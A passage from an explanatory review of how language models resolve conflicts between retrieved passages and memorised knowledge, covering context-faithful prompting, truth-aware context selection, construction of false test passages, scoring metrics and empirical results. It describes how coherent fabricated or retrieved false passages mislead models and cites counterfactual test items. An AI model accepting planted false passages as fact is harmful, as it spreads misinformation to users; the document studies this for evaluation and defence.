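# Context-faithful prompting and truth-aware context selection against misleading passages

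## How a passage can correct a model or mislead it

Context-faithful prompting and truth-aware context selection are two techniques for controlling how a large language model uses a text supplied with a question. Context-faithful prompting phrases the request so that the model takes its answer from the text. Truth-aware context selection hides the parts of the text that the model appears to represent as false. Both techniques exist because a model can answer from what it learned in training or from the supplied text, and these sometimes disagree.

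### Memory and context

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts a very large body of text well. The weights end up holding a good deal of factual information, which Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls parametric knowledge. A model given only the question "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" must answer from this knowledge, or more plainly, from memory. Researchers call such a reply a closed-book answer.

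Context is the text supplied with the question. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, include in it the user's prompt, the earlier conversation and any retrieved documents. A passage is one piece of context, such as a single retrieved paragraph. Yu, Zhang and Feng (2024), in *Truth-Aware Context Selection*, point out that the context and the model's parameters, which hold its memory, jointly determine the next token. Neither automatically overrides the other.

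Passages are usually supplied because a model's memory is hard to maintain. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, observed that a model cannot easily extend or revise what it has stored, and that it gives little insight into where an answer came from. Their remedy, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searches for relevant passages when a question arrives and gives them to the model.

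Their system worked as follows. They cut a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 into 21 million pieces of 100 words each. One neural network turned every piece into a vector, a list of numbers, and another did the same for the question. A retriever then picked the few pieces whose vectors had the largest inner product with the question's vector, which roughly means the pieces closest to it in subject. A language model, the generator, read each of these pieces joined to the question. In the version of the system that uses one passage for the whole answer, the probability of an answer y to a question x is approximately

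p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages z. The first factor is the weight that the retriever gives to a passage. The second is the probability that the generator gives to the answer after reading that passage. To bring the system up to date, its operators can replace the collection of passages and leave the generator alone. Many later systems skip the joint training and simply paste the passages into the prompt of a finished model, but the division of labour is the same.

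Neither factor in the formula measures whether a passage is true. The first measures how well a passage fits the question, and a false paragraph about a football game can fit a question about that game as well as a true one. The second depends on both the passage and the model's memory. Lewis and colleagues noticed this when their generator wrote about Hemingway. Once it had begun a title with "The Sun", it could apparently finish *The Sun Also Rises* without depending on any particular document, and the same kind of model without retrieval also completed the title.

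### When the sources disagree

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between the context and the model's memory, or between two passages. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) formalised the first kind in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. In their example, a model has learned that the United States fought Germany in the First World War, but receives a passage in which the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917.

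Xu and colleagues also describe conflict between passages, which arises when a search returns, say, an accurate page and a fabricated one, or an old article and its update. They describe conflict within a model's memory as well, where the model answers the same question differently when the wording changes. Two passages can conflict without either being false. For example, two articles that name different mayors may each have been right when they were published. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) sorts conflicts between passages into six types: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity.

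Xu and colleagues give two main causes of conflict between a model's context and its memory. Facts can change after training ends, leaving the memory outdated while the passage is current. Someone can also put false information, by mistake or on purpose, into the web pages or conversations that supply the context. They treat the context as correct in the first case and incorrect in the second, and they complain that existing remedies have contradictory aims because their designers don't distinguish between the two.

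### The four cases

A model's memory can be right or wrong on a given question, and a passage can be true or false, which makes four cases. The table gives the outcome of each case under two policies, always answering from the passage and always answering from memory. Memory also counts as wrong when the model has no answer.

| Memory | Passage | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
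| right | true | right | right |
| wrong | true | right | wrong |
| right | false | wrong | right |
| wrong | false | wrong | wrong |

In the top row there is no conflict to resolve. In the bottom row neither policy helps, and the best a model can do is abstain (decline to answer) unless the system finds a better passage. Memory and passage may even agree there, if the training data contained the same popular error, and then the system can't use a conflict between them to detect the problem. The policies give different results only in the middle rows. Yu and colleagues based their scores on just these two rows, measuring how often a model accepts a true passage where its closed-book answer was wrong and how often it resists an untruthful passage where its closed-book answer was right.

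*Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives one example of a passage that corrects a model and one of a passage that misleads it. In the correcting example, shown in the second row of the table, the passage describes Elon Musk as a business magnate and investor who is the owner and CEO of Twitter, and the question asks who the CEO of Twitter is. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered "Jack Dorsey" because its training data ended before the last quarter of 2021, while Dorsey was still CEO. The passage is more recent than the training data, so a model that follows it answers correctly.

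The other example concerns the 2017 Super Bowl LI halftime show, which Lady Gaga headlined. Zhou and colleagues gave the model a passage in which they had replaced her name with "Bosco" but left in a medley of her songs, including material from her recent album *Joanne*. With a plain prompt, the model answered "Lady Gaga", which is the case in the third row. The model answered correctly by ignoring the passage, which would have led it to a false answer.

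So the rule "follow the passage" corrects the first answer but would make the second wrong. In both conflicts, the passage names one person and the model's memory supplies another. The kind of fact at stake is a partial clue to which is right. Augenstein describes a division of facts into static ones, which never change, temporal ones, which change over time, and disputable ones, which depend on the viewpoint. Who runs a company is a temporal fact, so a memory of it can go stale. Who sang at a game in 2017 is a static fact, so if passage and memory differ, one of them was wrong from the start. But this does not settle which one, since a model can learn a static fact wrongly, and a passage about a temporal fact can also be false or out of date. For example, the sentence that names Musk as CEO is true only while he holds the job.

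### Faithful to the context, true to the world

An answer is context-faithful if it follows the supplied context, even if that context is false. It is truthful if it agrees with the facts, even if no passage supports it. A reader can check faithfulness using only the question, the passage and the answer, but needs outside evidence to check truthfulness.

The two examples include every combination of faithful and truthful answers. "Elon Musk" was both faithful to its passage and truthful, "Jack Dorsey" was neither, "Bosco" was faithful but untruthful, and "Lady Gaga" was truthful but unfaithful. Faithfulness also applies when the passage does not contain an answer. Zhou and colleagues describe a prompt that asks whether Bill Gates founded Microsoft, where the only context is that he was born in Seattle. The model answered yes, which is true, but they count the answer as unfaithful because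 the passage does not bear on the question. The faithful reply is "I don't know".

Much of the literature uses "hallucination", the production of fluent but unfounded text, to cover failures of both factuality and faithfulness. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucination, where the output departs from verifiable facts, from faithfulness hallucination, where the output contradicts, ignores or adds to the input. *HalluLens* (2025) proposes reserving the word for departures from the input or the training data and treating factuality separately, because text can meet either standard without meeting the other.

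Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to bring these usages together. They argue that any judgement that a model has hallucinated presupposes a reference world, which determines what counts as true, and a conflict policy, which determines which source takes precedence when sources disagree. A third component specifies how much of that world the model can see. An output counts as a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that is false under these choices. In their example, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher who works on open-domain question answering might not, because it is true. The definition tests faithfulness if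 the reference world is the passage, and truthfulness if it is the actual world.

### Which authority a task calls for

For some tasks, the passage is the authority. Reading comprehension asks questions about a given text, and information extraction turns facts from documents into a structured record. Zhou and colleagues hold that a model doing such work should always take its knowledge from the context. If an analyst uses a model to record which executives a set of news reports names, and the model silently replaces a name with the one it remembers, the record no longer reflects the reports, even when the remembered name is correct. Longpre and colleagues similarly argue that in a retrieval system, a reader model that ignores the retrieved text makes the whole system harder to interpret and cannot keep up with facts that change.

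In open question answering, by contrast, somebody who asks a search assistant who headlined a halftime show wants the name of the person who actually sang. The passage is evidence about the world, and it may be wrong. The argument from changing facts therefore supports following the passage only when the newer text is also accurate. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that accepts deceptive text without scrutiny may spread misinformation, and they conclude that blind faithfulness to either context or memory is undesirable.

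Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, argue that most earlier studies did not test this choice, because they asked models questions about a passage and so assumed that the model should follow it. Their own tests hold the underlying knowledge fixed and vary the task. One task requires the model to answer only from the passage, while another uses the passage as a distraction and requires an answer from memory. When a task calls on both sources, they expect the model to report both answers and explain the contradiction. Reporting both leaves the decision to the user, which is useful when the facts are disputable but less helpful to someone who just wants to know who sang a song.

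On this view, a good part of the dispute is about what the user has asked for, which a plain question often leaves unclear. When Zhou and colleagues mark "Lady Gaga" as an error and "Bosco" as correct, they treat the halftime question as reading comprehension. If someone typed the same question into a search assistant, the marking should be reversed. Definitions can also hide this choice. In their worked example of RAG, Liu and colleagues let retrieved documents override memory, and they stipulate in the rules of the reference world that those documents are factually correct. They are right to state this assumption, but the policy is no longer justified once a retrieved passage is false.

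### The failure each method addresses

Context-faithful prompting addresses the Twitter case, in which a model is given the right answer in a passage but repeats an old one from memory. Zhou and colleagues change the prompt so that the model uses the passage, for instance by presenting it as a narrator's statement and asking for the narrator's opinion. The method assumes that the context is reliable, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They write that retrieved text may be wrong or contradictory, and that judging it depends on factors such as its source's trustworthiness and timeliness, which they leave outside their work. They use altered passages to measure whether an answer follows the text, not to recommend that models accept false passages in use.

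Truth-aware context selection (TACS) addresses the problem in the Super Bowl case. Yu and colleagues observe that untruthful text from users or search tools easily misleads models. Their method looks for signs of falsehood in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, and masks the suspect parts before the model answers. The aim is to keep true passages and drop false ones, so that the model still benefits from retrieval. But TACS uses only the model's own knowledge to judge what is true. In the Twitter case that knowledge is out of date, so TACS could mask the sentence that would have corrected the model.

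## How false passages are made for tests, and how answers are scored

To measure how often a method hides a true sentence or lets a false one through, experimenters need to know in advance which passages are true and which are false. Most of them make the false ones. How they make them matters, because a model can easily reject a crude fake, while a polished one may be more persuasive than anything a search engine would return. The choice of score matters at least as much, since the same answers can do very well on one score and very badly on another.

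### Swapping the answer in a true passage

Longpre and colleagues start with a question, its right answer and a true passage that contains the answer. They use a named-entity recogniser to check whether the answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location, and drop the question if it is not. They then replace every mention of the answer in the passage with another entity, which becomes the answer that the passage supports.

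One test question asks whom you meet at the gates of heaven, and the true passage names Saint Peter as the guard. The replacement for his name can be chosen in four ways. A corpus substitution draws a random answer of the same type from the same dataset, so the passage might name Mary Quant instead. A popularity substitution uses an entity of the same type whose Wikipedia page gets a chosen number of monthly views. A type swap uses an answer of a different type, such as the United Nations, to test how a model handles nonsense. An alias substitution uses another name for the same person, "Simon Peter", and serves as a control because both names are correct.

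The edits make some passages worse. Longpre and colleagues graded 80 to 100 passages of each kind by hand. After a corpus substitution, they found the new name grammatical in 84% of passages, compared with 98% for the originals, and a human reader identified the intended answer in 82%, compared with 91%. So when a model misses the substituted answer, the test passage itself is sometimes flawed.

A larger problem is that the swap changes only the name. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example of a sentence about Washington D.C. that becomes "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", and they suspect that the leftover details led it to the original answer. The medley of Lady Gaga's songs in the "Bosco" passage is the same kind of leftover. A swapped passage is therefore easier to resist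 than a coherent false one, so tests that use swapped passages may understate how easily models are misled. They may also overstate how much models resist correction, since a genuine correction would not contain contradictory details.

Zhou and colleagues use a variant for relation extraction, the task of stating how two entities in a text are related. They find another real passage in which two entities of the same types have a different relation, and replace their names with the original pair, so the surrounding wording fits the new relation.

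### Having a model write the evidence

Xie and colleagues wanted false evidence that reads well throughout, so they had a language model write it from scratch. Their dataset, known as ConflictQA, takes four steps to build:

1. They ask a model a question closed-book and have it write out the background that supports its answer. If it replies that it doesn't know, they discard the question.
2. They change the answer, either to another entity of the same type or, for yes-or-no questions, to its opposite. ChatGPT then writes a passage in support of the changed answer.
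3. A second model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, checks that each passage really supports its answer. Xie and colleagues checked 200 of its judgements by hand and found 99% correct.
4. They show the tested model its own background text as evidence and ask again. If the answer changes, they conclude that the memory was not firm and drop the question.

The last step removed between 2.3% and 16.6% of the questions about entities, depending on the model. One finished passage states that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites a royal palace, a government website and several museums as evidence.

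These passages are coherent and unusually direct. ChatGPT wrote each one to support a particular answer, so the passages have none of the hedging or irrelevant material of an ordinary web page. That probably makes them more likely to mislead a model than most false text a search would find, though an attacker could write passages just like them.

The opposing passages in ConflictQA can be true, because Xie and colleagues keep questions on which the model's memory is wrong. In one case, a model recalled that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The Cardinal*, and the opposing passage correctly named Otto Preminger. When Yu and colleagues used the opposing passages to test TACS, true ones outnumbered false ones by four to one. A model that follows these passages therefore accepts corrections on some questions and falsehoods on others, and a score based only on whether its answer matches the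 passage or its memory can't distinguish the two.

### Collecting real pages

Experimenters can search for real passages that disagree instead of writing false ones. Liu, Ning and colleagues did this to build the QACC dataset, described in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024). They took questions that an earlier dataset had labelled unambiguous, retrieved up to ten Google results for each, and paid crowdworkers to read them. A question counts as conflicting if a reader who saw the results one at a time would give at least two different answers. About 25% of the questions met this definition. For the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album, for example, the results supported July 2011, June 2003 and the end of the 2010s.

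The 25% is approximate because only one worker labelled each question. When one of the researchers relabelled 50 of them, agreement on whether a conflict existed was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.615, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed on the right answer in 88% of cases. The workers' most common reason for choosing an answer was that most of the results supported it, which could inflate the scores of any method that also picks the majority answer. QACC is hard in a way that forged passages are not, because a wrong snippet may be about a similar but different album or year and show no sign of alteration.

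Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built the DRUID dataset from 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed. For each claim they collected up to five pieces of evidence. One was the fact-checker's summary, and the rest were the top-ranked paragraphs from Google and Bing results. Two people labelled every piece for relevance and for whether it supports or refutes the claim. Half of the automatically retrieved pieces neither clearly supported nor clearly refuted the claim, or had too little information to settle it. Synthetic datasets exclude such evidence by design.

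Evidence in test datasets often clashes with the memory of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The model's memory clashed with 97% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact, a dataset of counterfactual statements built from templates, 71% of the refuting evidence in ConflictQA, and 58% of the supporting evidence in DRUID. These are different kinds of evidence, so the comparison is loose. Even 58% is probably high for everyday searches, since DRUID's claims come from fact-checkers, who choose claims that somebody disputes.

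*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGuard, a dataset focused on misleading text. It pairs 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates, all rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with 16,331 Reddit posts. To label a post, Zeng and colleagues gave it to GPT-4 with the claim and asked for a verdict. They labelled the post supporting if GPT-4's verdict matched PolitiFact's, misleading if it contradicted PolitiFact's, and irrelevant if the post did not help to verify the claim. They labelled about 11% of the posts misleading.

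This labelling is easy but circular. A post is labelled misleading if it misled GPT-4, so a false post that did not mislead GPT-4 would count as supporting. The misleading group contains only posts that misled one strong model, so the large drops in accuracy that Zeng and colleagues report for this group overstate the danger of an average bad post. Some of these posts contain nothing false. One post gave accurate figures for 2024, but the claim was about job growth in the 2000s. *MisleadQA* (2026) tests this sort of passage separately and finds that true passages outside the scope of the question mislead models, though much less often than false ones.

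Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, also draw on Reddit, but use people for the final check. To build RedditQA, they use OpenAI's GPT-4o to flag posts that may contain a factual error. GPT-4o then writes a multiple-choice question that the error would lead a reader to answer wrongly. Human annotators confirm the right answer from an authoritative source, check that the post leads to the wrong one, and attach a true passage for comparison. The false passages therefore contain ordinary human mistakes, but only ones that GPT-4o could detect.

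### Keeping the questions a model already knows

Many tests include only questions that a model answers correctly closed-book, meaning without a passage. Zhou and colleagues explain that they can't measure whether a model updates a memorised answer unless it has memorised one. The same applies to testing whether a model resists false passages. If a model has learned nothing about a film and repeats a false passage about its producer, the error shows a lack of knowledge more than a tendency to abandon correct answers.

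The filters differ. Longpre and colleagues kept questions that a model answered correctly when given the unaltered passage, so the model may have read the answer there rather than remembered it. Xie and colleagues kept any answer the model held firmly from memory, right or wrong. On a multiple-choice test, a model can also pass a closed-book filter by a lucky guess. *MisleadQA* checked for this by requiring the right answer under three orders of the options. With this stricter filter, both false and out-of-scope passages misled models less often.

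A closed-book filter gives each model its own set of questions, which makes models hard to compare. In Xie and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT correctly answered 44.6% of the entity questions from memory and Llama 2 7B answered 24.1%. A filtered test would give ChatGPT nearly twice as many questions, probably including more obscure ones on which its memory is weaker. The filter also removes the questions a model gets wrong from memory, so the test can't show whether a passage would have corrected the model. If all the passages are also false, the test can measure only the harm they do.

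### Scores for following and resisting

The score with the longest use in this literature is the memorization ratio of Longpre and colleagues. Let p_o be the share of replies that give the original answer, and p_s the share that give the substituted one. Then

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

A ratio of 0 means that the model always follows the passage, which Zhou and colleagues treat as perfect faithfulness. They count a reply if it contains the answer anywhere, and this lenient rule raises the scores. With a plain prompt, 59.0% of GPT-3.5's replies to their reading questions contained the substituted answer, but only 6.2% consisted of that answer alone.

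The ratio excludes replies that give neither answer. A model that gives the substituted answer 90 times and the original 10 times has an M_R of 10%. A model that gives the substituted answer nine times and the original once, and declines to answer the other 90 questions, has the same M_R. The ratio also doesn't reflect shifts in probability that leave the model's answer unchanged. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) points out that a passage can lower the probability of the remembered answer from 95% to 51% without affecting M_R.

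Hagström and colleagues therefore score probabilities. Their model judges a claim as true, false or neither, once without evidence and once with it. For each verdict t, they express the change in its probability as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction:

Δ(t) = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before) if the probability rises

Δ(t) = (P_after − P_before) / P_before if it falls

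The accumulated context usage (ACU) is the average of Δ(t) over the three verdicts, after reversing the sign for the two that the evidence does not favour. Suppose evidence refutes a claim, and the probability of "false" rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while "true" falls from 0.7 to 0.35 and "neither" from 0.1 to 0.05. Each probability has moved half as far as it could in the right direction, so the ACU is 0.5. A negative score means the model moved away from the evidence. Hagström and colleagues often saw this with refuting evidence in the synthetic datasets but rarely in DRUID, which suggests that artificial passages exaggerate the effect.

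M_R and ACU measure only whether a model uses its context. A study that is worried about deception needs a score tied to the truth. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) uses the misinformation susceptibility rate. If K is the set of questions that a model answers correctly closed-book, and W is the set on which it picks the false passage's answer, then

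MSR = 100 × |K ∩ W| / |K|

where the bars count the questions in a set. All of K stays in the denominator, so a reply that matches neither answer no longer disappears as it does in M_R. A low rate is good here, but a model could reach zero by ignoring everything it reads.

Yu and colleagues guard against this by scoring true and false passages separately. Let T be the set of questions that come with a true passage and C the set that the model answers correctly once it has a passage. A bar before a set's name would be confusing, so write "not K" for the questions outside K:

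TA = |C ∩ not K ∩ T| / |not K ∩ T|

UR = |C ∩ K ∩ not T| / |K ∩ not T|

DA = (TA + UR) / 2

The truthful-information acceptance rate (TA) is the share of questions the model gets wrong on its own that it answers correctly when given a true passage. The untruthful-information resistance rate (UR) is the share of questions the model gets right on its own that it still answers correctly when given a false passage. The disturbance adaptation rate (DA) is the mean of TA and UR.

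Huang and colleagues use a simpler pair of figures. They ask every question twice, once with a true passage and once with a false one, and call the model's accuracy in the two conditions Acc_t and Acc_f. Their score for what they call situated faithfulness is

SF = (Acc_t + Acc_f) / 2

Acc_t can reach 100%, but Acc_f can't normally exceed the model's closed-book accuracy, because a false passage doesn't help the model answer a question it couldn't answer without it. The ceiling for SF is therefore halfway between the closed-book accuracy and 100%.

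### Three models under the same scores

A hypothetical test has 100 questions, each asked once with a true passage and once with a false one. Three models each know the answers to 50 of them. Model A follows every passage, and Model B ignores every passage. On questions Model C can't answer alone, it accepts 80% of the true passages. On questions it knows, it keeps its right answer when the passage is true and resists 70% of the false passages, giving the passage's answer for the other 30%.

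With true passages, Model C gets its 50 known questions right and another 40 from the passages, so Acc_t is 90%. With false passages it keeps 35 of its 50 known answers and has no way to get the others, so Acc_f is 35%. Computing M_R and MSR on the known questions with false passages gives these results, in per cent:

| Score | A: follows all | B: ignores all | C: selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| M_R (lower is more context-faithful) | 0 | 100 | 70 |
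| MSR (lower is better) | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| TA | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| UR | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| DA | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Acc_t | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Acc_f | 0 | 50 | 35 |
| SF (ceiling 75) | 50 | 50 | 62.5 |

Model A ranks first on M_R and Model B ranks first on MSR. Model C, the only one of the three that distinguishes true passages from false ones, ranks first only on DA and SF.

DA and SF are equal here because the models answer half of the questions correctly closed-book. If they answered 90% correctly, Model A's SF would still be 50. Model B's SF always equals its closed-book accuracy, so it would rise to 90, while Model C's would rise only to 80.5. With the rates assumed here, Model B has a higher SF than Model C once closed-book accuracy passes about 73%, even though it ignores every passage. DA would stay at 50 for Model B and 75 for Model C because it leaves out the questions on which passage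 and memory are both right or both wrong. A high SF from a model with high closed-book accuracy may therefore show little more than that the model relied on its memory.

Both averages also give true and false passages equal weight. If only one passage in ten were false, the original Model A would answer 90% of questions correctly and Model C 84.5%. Model C scores higher only when more than about 22% of passages are false. Users of a carefully edited collection might reasonably prefer Model A, which answers from whatever passage it is given.

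### Scoring a refusal

TA, UR and SF score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. This is harsh when both the model's memory and the passage are wrong, because declining is then the best available reply. To score abstention fairly, a test must include both questions the model should decline and questions it should answer.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with a sufficient context, which holds the information needed to answer it, and an insufficient one, which lacks it. It sorts replies into abstentions, correct answers and wrong answers. Two rates follow from these counts:

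Answer rate when the model should abstain = (correct + wrong) / all replies to insufficient contexts

False abstention cost = abstentions / all replies to sufficient contexts

Even correct answers count against the model in the first rate, because they probably come from memory, as "yes" did in the Bill Gates example. Neither rate is informative alone, because a model that always says "I don't know" has a perfect answer rate of zero and a false abstention rate of 100%. The false abstention rate is also a rough measure, since some of the lost answers would have been wrong. A stricter version would count only abstentions on questions that the model answers correctly when it cannot decline.

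*MisleadQA* reports each outcome separately, so readers can decide how bad an abstention is. With true but out-of-scope passages, models gave the right answer on 56.84% of items, gave the misleading answer on 29.26%, abstained on 12.17% and gave some other wrong answer on 1.73%.

A model can also rate a claim as untrustworthy and still act on it. *Beyond Belief* (2026) detects this by first asking a model to rate a claim's credibility on a seven-point scale and then, in the same conversation, asking for practical help in a situation the claim applies to. A reply counts as acting on a false claim if it endorses the claim as fact or gives a harmful instruction based on it, such as to pay a fee or skip a deadline.

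### Tests that reward the false answer

Some benchmarks score a false answer as correct when it matches the context. FaithEval, which Ming and colleagues released in 2024, contains 4,992 question-context pairs, according to *aiXamine* (2025). In one of its three parts, the context lacks the answer and the model should reply "unknown". In another, documents contradict each other and the model should report the conflict. In the counterfactual part, the context contradicts common sense or general knowledge and the model should answer as the context does. *HalluLens* describes the scoring as an automatic search for the expected answer in the reply.

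A single FaithEval average therefore rewards both caution and obedience to the context. A model that flagged the errors in the counterfactual contexts and answered truthfully would lose marks. *Thomson* (2026), which relates the benchmark to legal practice, uses only the 3,900 items with missing or contradictory information, so its results don't reward repeating a falsehood. One of these items gives 2009 data for people who drove alone but only 2015 data for carpoolers, and asks which group was larger in 2009.

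*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConFiQA, a benchmark that always counts the counterfactual answer as correct. Bi and colleagues chose facts about very popular Wikipedia subjects so that models would remember them well. They had GPT-4 write a true description containing each fact, then swapped in a false one along with its aliases and word forms. The benchmark has three sets of 6,000 questions. Questions in the first set need a single fact. Those in the other two need a chain of two to four facts, with one fact falsified in one set and all of them in the other. In one chain, the false facts are that the footballer Bobby Moore is American and that Željko Komšić is president of the United States. When asked for the head of state of Moore's country, a model is marked right for "Željko Komšić" and wrong for "Charles III".

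On the questions with every link falsified, GPT-4o had a memorization ratio of about 95%. But it gave the original answer in only 30.3% of its replies and the counterfactual answer in 1.6%, while about two thirds gave neither. The ratio alone therefore makes GPT-4o seem to answer from memory far more often than it did. Bi and colleagues interpret high ratios as poor alignment, which is fair only for tasks where the model is supposed to follow the passage.

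### Who marks the answers

Short answers can be marked automatically, but a reply may contain both the passage's answer and the one from the model's memory, as in "the text says Komšić, but it is actually Charles III". Xie and colleagues avoid this by making the model choose between the memory answer, the opposing answer and "uncertain". Bi and colleagues do not count a reply as giving the counterfactual answer if it negates that answer or also gives the original. For longer text, researchers usually have another language model judge the replies, and its biases affect the scores.

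In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) measured how much memory interferes with a model's reading of its input. They gave nine open-weight models small sets of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked them to write the facts as sentences in four languages. Some sets were true, some were counterfactual and some used invented entities. A judge model scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the input. If memory interferes, the counterfactual sets should score lower.

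When Kimi K3 was the judge, outputs for counterfactual inputs scored 0.049 points lower than outputs for true ones. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judged the same outputs, the difference was 0.177 points, more than three times as large. Kochelka and colleagues trusted Kimi K3 more because it agreed better with human markers. Its weighted kappa was 0.71 on both the 540 texts they used to tune the judge's instructions and 108 new ones, while DeepSeek's fell from 0.56 to 0.35. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the human markers but was too expensive to run on everything.

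Even the smaller difference may come from the scoring rather than the models under test. Compared with human markers, Kimi K3 was too generous by 0.35 points on true inputs but by only 0.16 on counterfactual ones, a bias several times larger than the effect found using its scores. These figures come from a task of writing sentences from a list of facts, so they can't simply be carried over to other tests, such as question answering. But a claim that a model resists or neglects counterfactual text needs the same check against human marks, made separately for true and false inputs, because good overall agreement can hide a bias toward one of them.

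## When models follow a false passage and when they keep to memory

In an early study of knowledge conflict, Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models often repeated a memorised answer even when the passage gave a different one. Two years later, Xie and colleagues found that models usually followed the passage. The two results are compatible because the passages differed in quality and the models had different training. Later studies, some of them on commercial models from 2025 and 2026, give a better idea of which features of a passage and which gaps in a model's memory matter most.

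### Stubborn readers and receptive chatbots

Longpre and colleagues tested Google's language model T5 after training it to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They trained one version on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and another on NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories. They then gave each version passages with the answer swapped for another of the same type. In most tests, the Natural Questions version gave the swapped-in answer no more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and the NewsQA version did so in up to 75%. Many of the other replies matched neither answer, and in a sample of 40 of these, nearly half were invented rather than taken from the passage.

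Most of the reliance on memory came from the question-answering training. For the Natural Questions version, the memorization ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers also occurred in the training set, but 1.5% on questions with new answers. The ratio was also higher when the training passages were poor, presumably because a model trained on passages that lack the answer learns to answer without them. Adding swapped passages to the training data reduced the ratio from 27.1% to 1.9%. On questions similar to those in training, the ratio also grew with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

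Xie and colleagues gave the same general-purpose chatbots both swapped passages and coherent ones that ChatGPT had written from scratch. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 mostly kept to memory when given swapped passages, even though the prompt told them to answer from the evidence. They mostly followed the coherent passages. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities whose popularity can be estimated from Wikipedia page views, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM 2 when two coherent passages both opposed the model's memory.

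The models were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the passages. A swapped passage still contains details that point to the original answer, which a coherent passage lacks. Xie and colleagues also read 50 cases in which a model resisted a coherent passage. Most involved either common knowledge that is hard to override or a passage that did not directly contradict the model's memory. Some of the opposing passages were true, so following them was not always a mistake.

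### Coherence, length and wording

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested how the coherence of a false context affects the answers of 31 open models, from a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to a Qwen3 with 32 billion. Their basic prompt is a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question about the same fact. When they replaced the bare statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same falsehood, every model gave the false answer more often. The increase ranged from 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

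Length could explain some of this, so Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement about a capital and the question. In Pythia 2.8B, an older research model, this raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. In many newer models it lowered the share, by as much as 38.8 points. Length alone therefore can't explain the effect of a coherent passage across all the models. Repetition also had a strong effect. When the prompt simply stated the falsehood twice, Pythia models of every size preferred the false answer in 85% to 97% of cases.

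The wording of the question could matter more than any of this. In the question-and-answer format, Qwen3 14B never gave the memorised capital. When the prompt instead ended with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the model gave the memorised capital 95% of the time. A figure for how often a model keeps to memory therefore means little without the prompt that produced it. Fouilhé and colleagues also fed every model raw text without the usual chat formatting, so their percentages may not apply to a chatbot in ordinary use.

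Larger models in this study generally kept to memory more, as in the T5 experiments, partly because small models often had no answer in memory. The Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test, even without a false statement in the prompt. The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant had no consistent effect. It raised the use of memory by about 21 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral 3 models and lowered it by about 13 points in Qwen3.

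### Implausible claims

A model is less likely to repeat a false claim when the claim is absurd, provided it has firmly memorized the right answer. Longpre and colleagues tested this by replacing the answer in a passage with one of the wrong type. When they replaced a number or date with a name, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training. When the original answer was a name, T5 was more likely to repeat the replacement. On questions with unfamiliar answers, it rarely gave the original answer, whatever the replacement.

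Sun and colleagues compared plausible and implausible contradictions on a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For example, if a model's answer from memory is that a boulder thrown out by an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a passage that attributes them to the gravity of Mars is a plausible contradiction, and one that attributes them to a dance party is an implausible one. They told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and choose one of four answers from its own knowledge. It chose the answer it had given from memory 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible and 33.7% when it was plausible.

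An absurd passage lowered GPT-5.2's score by 17 points even though the model had instructions to disregard it. The plausible passages came from datasets in which a question has more than one acceptable answer, so the 33.7% figure shows how strongly a passage can pull a model away from its memory, not how often the model accepted a falsehood.

### What the model knew beforehand

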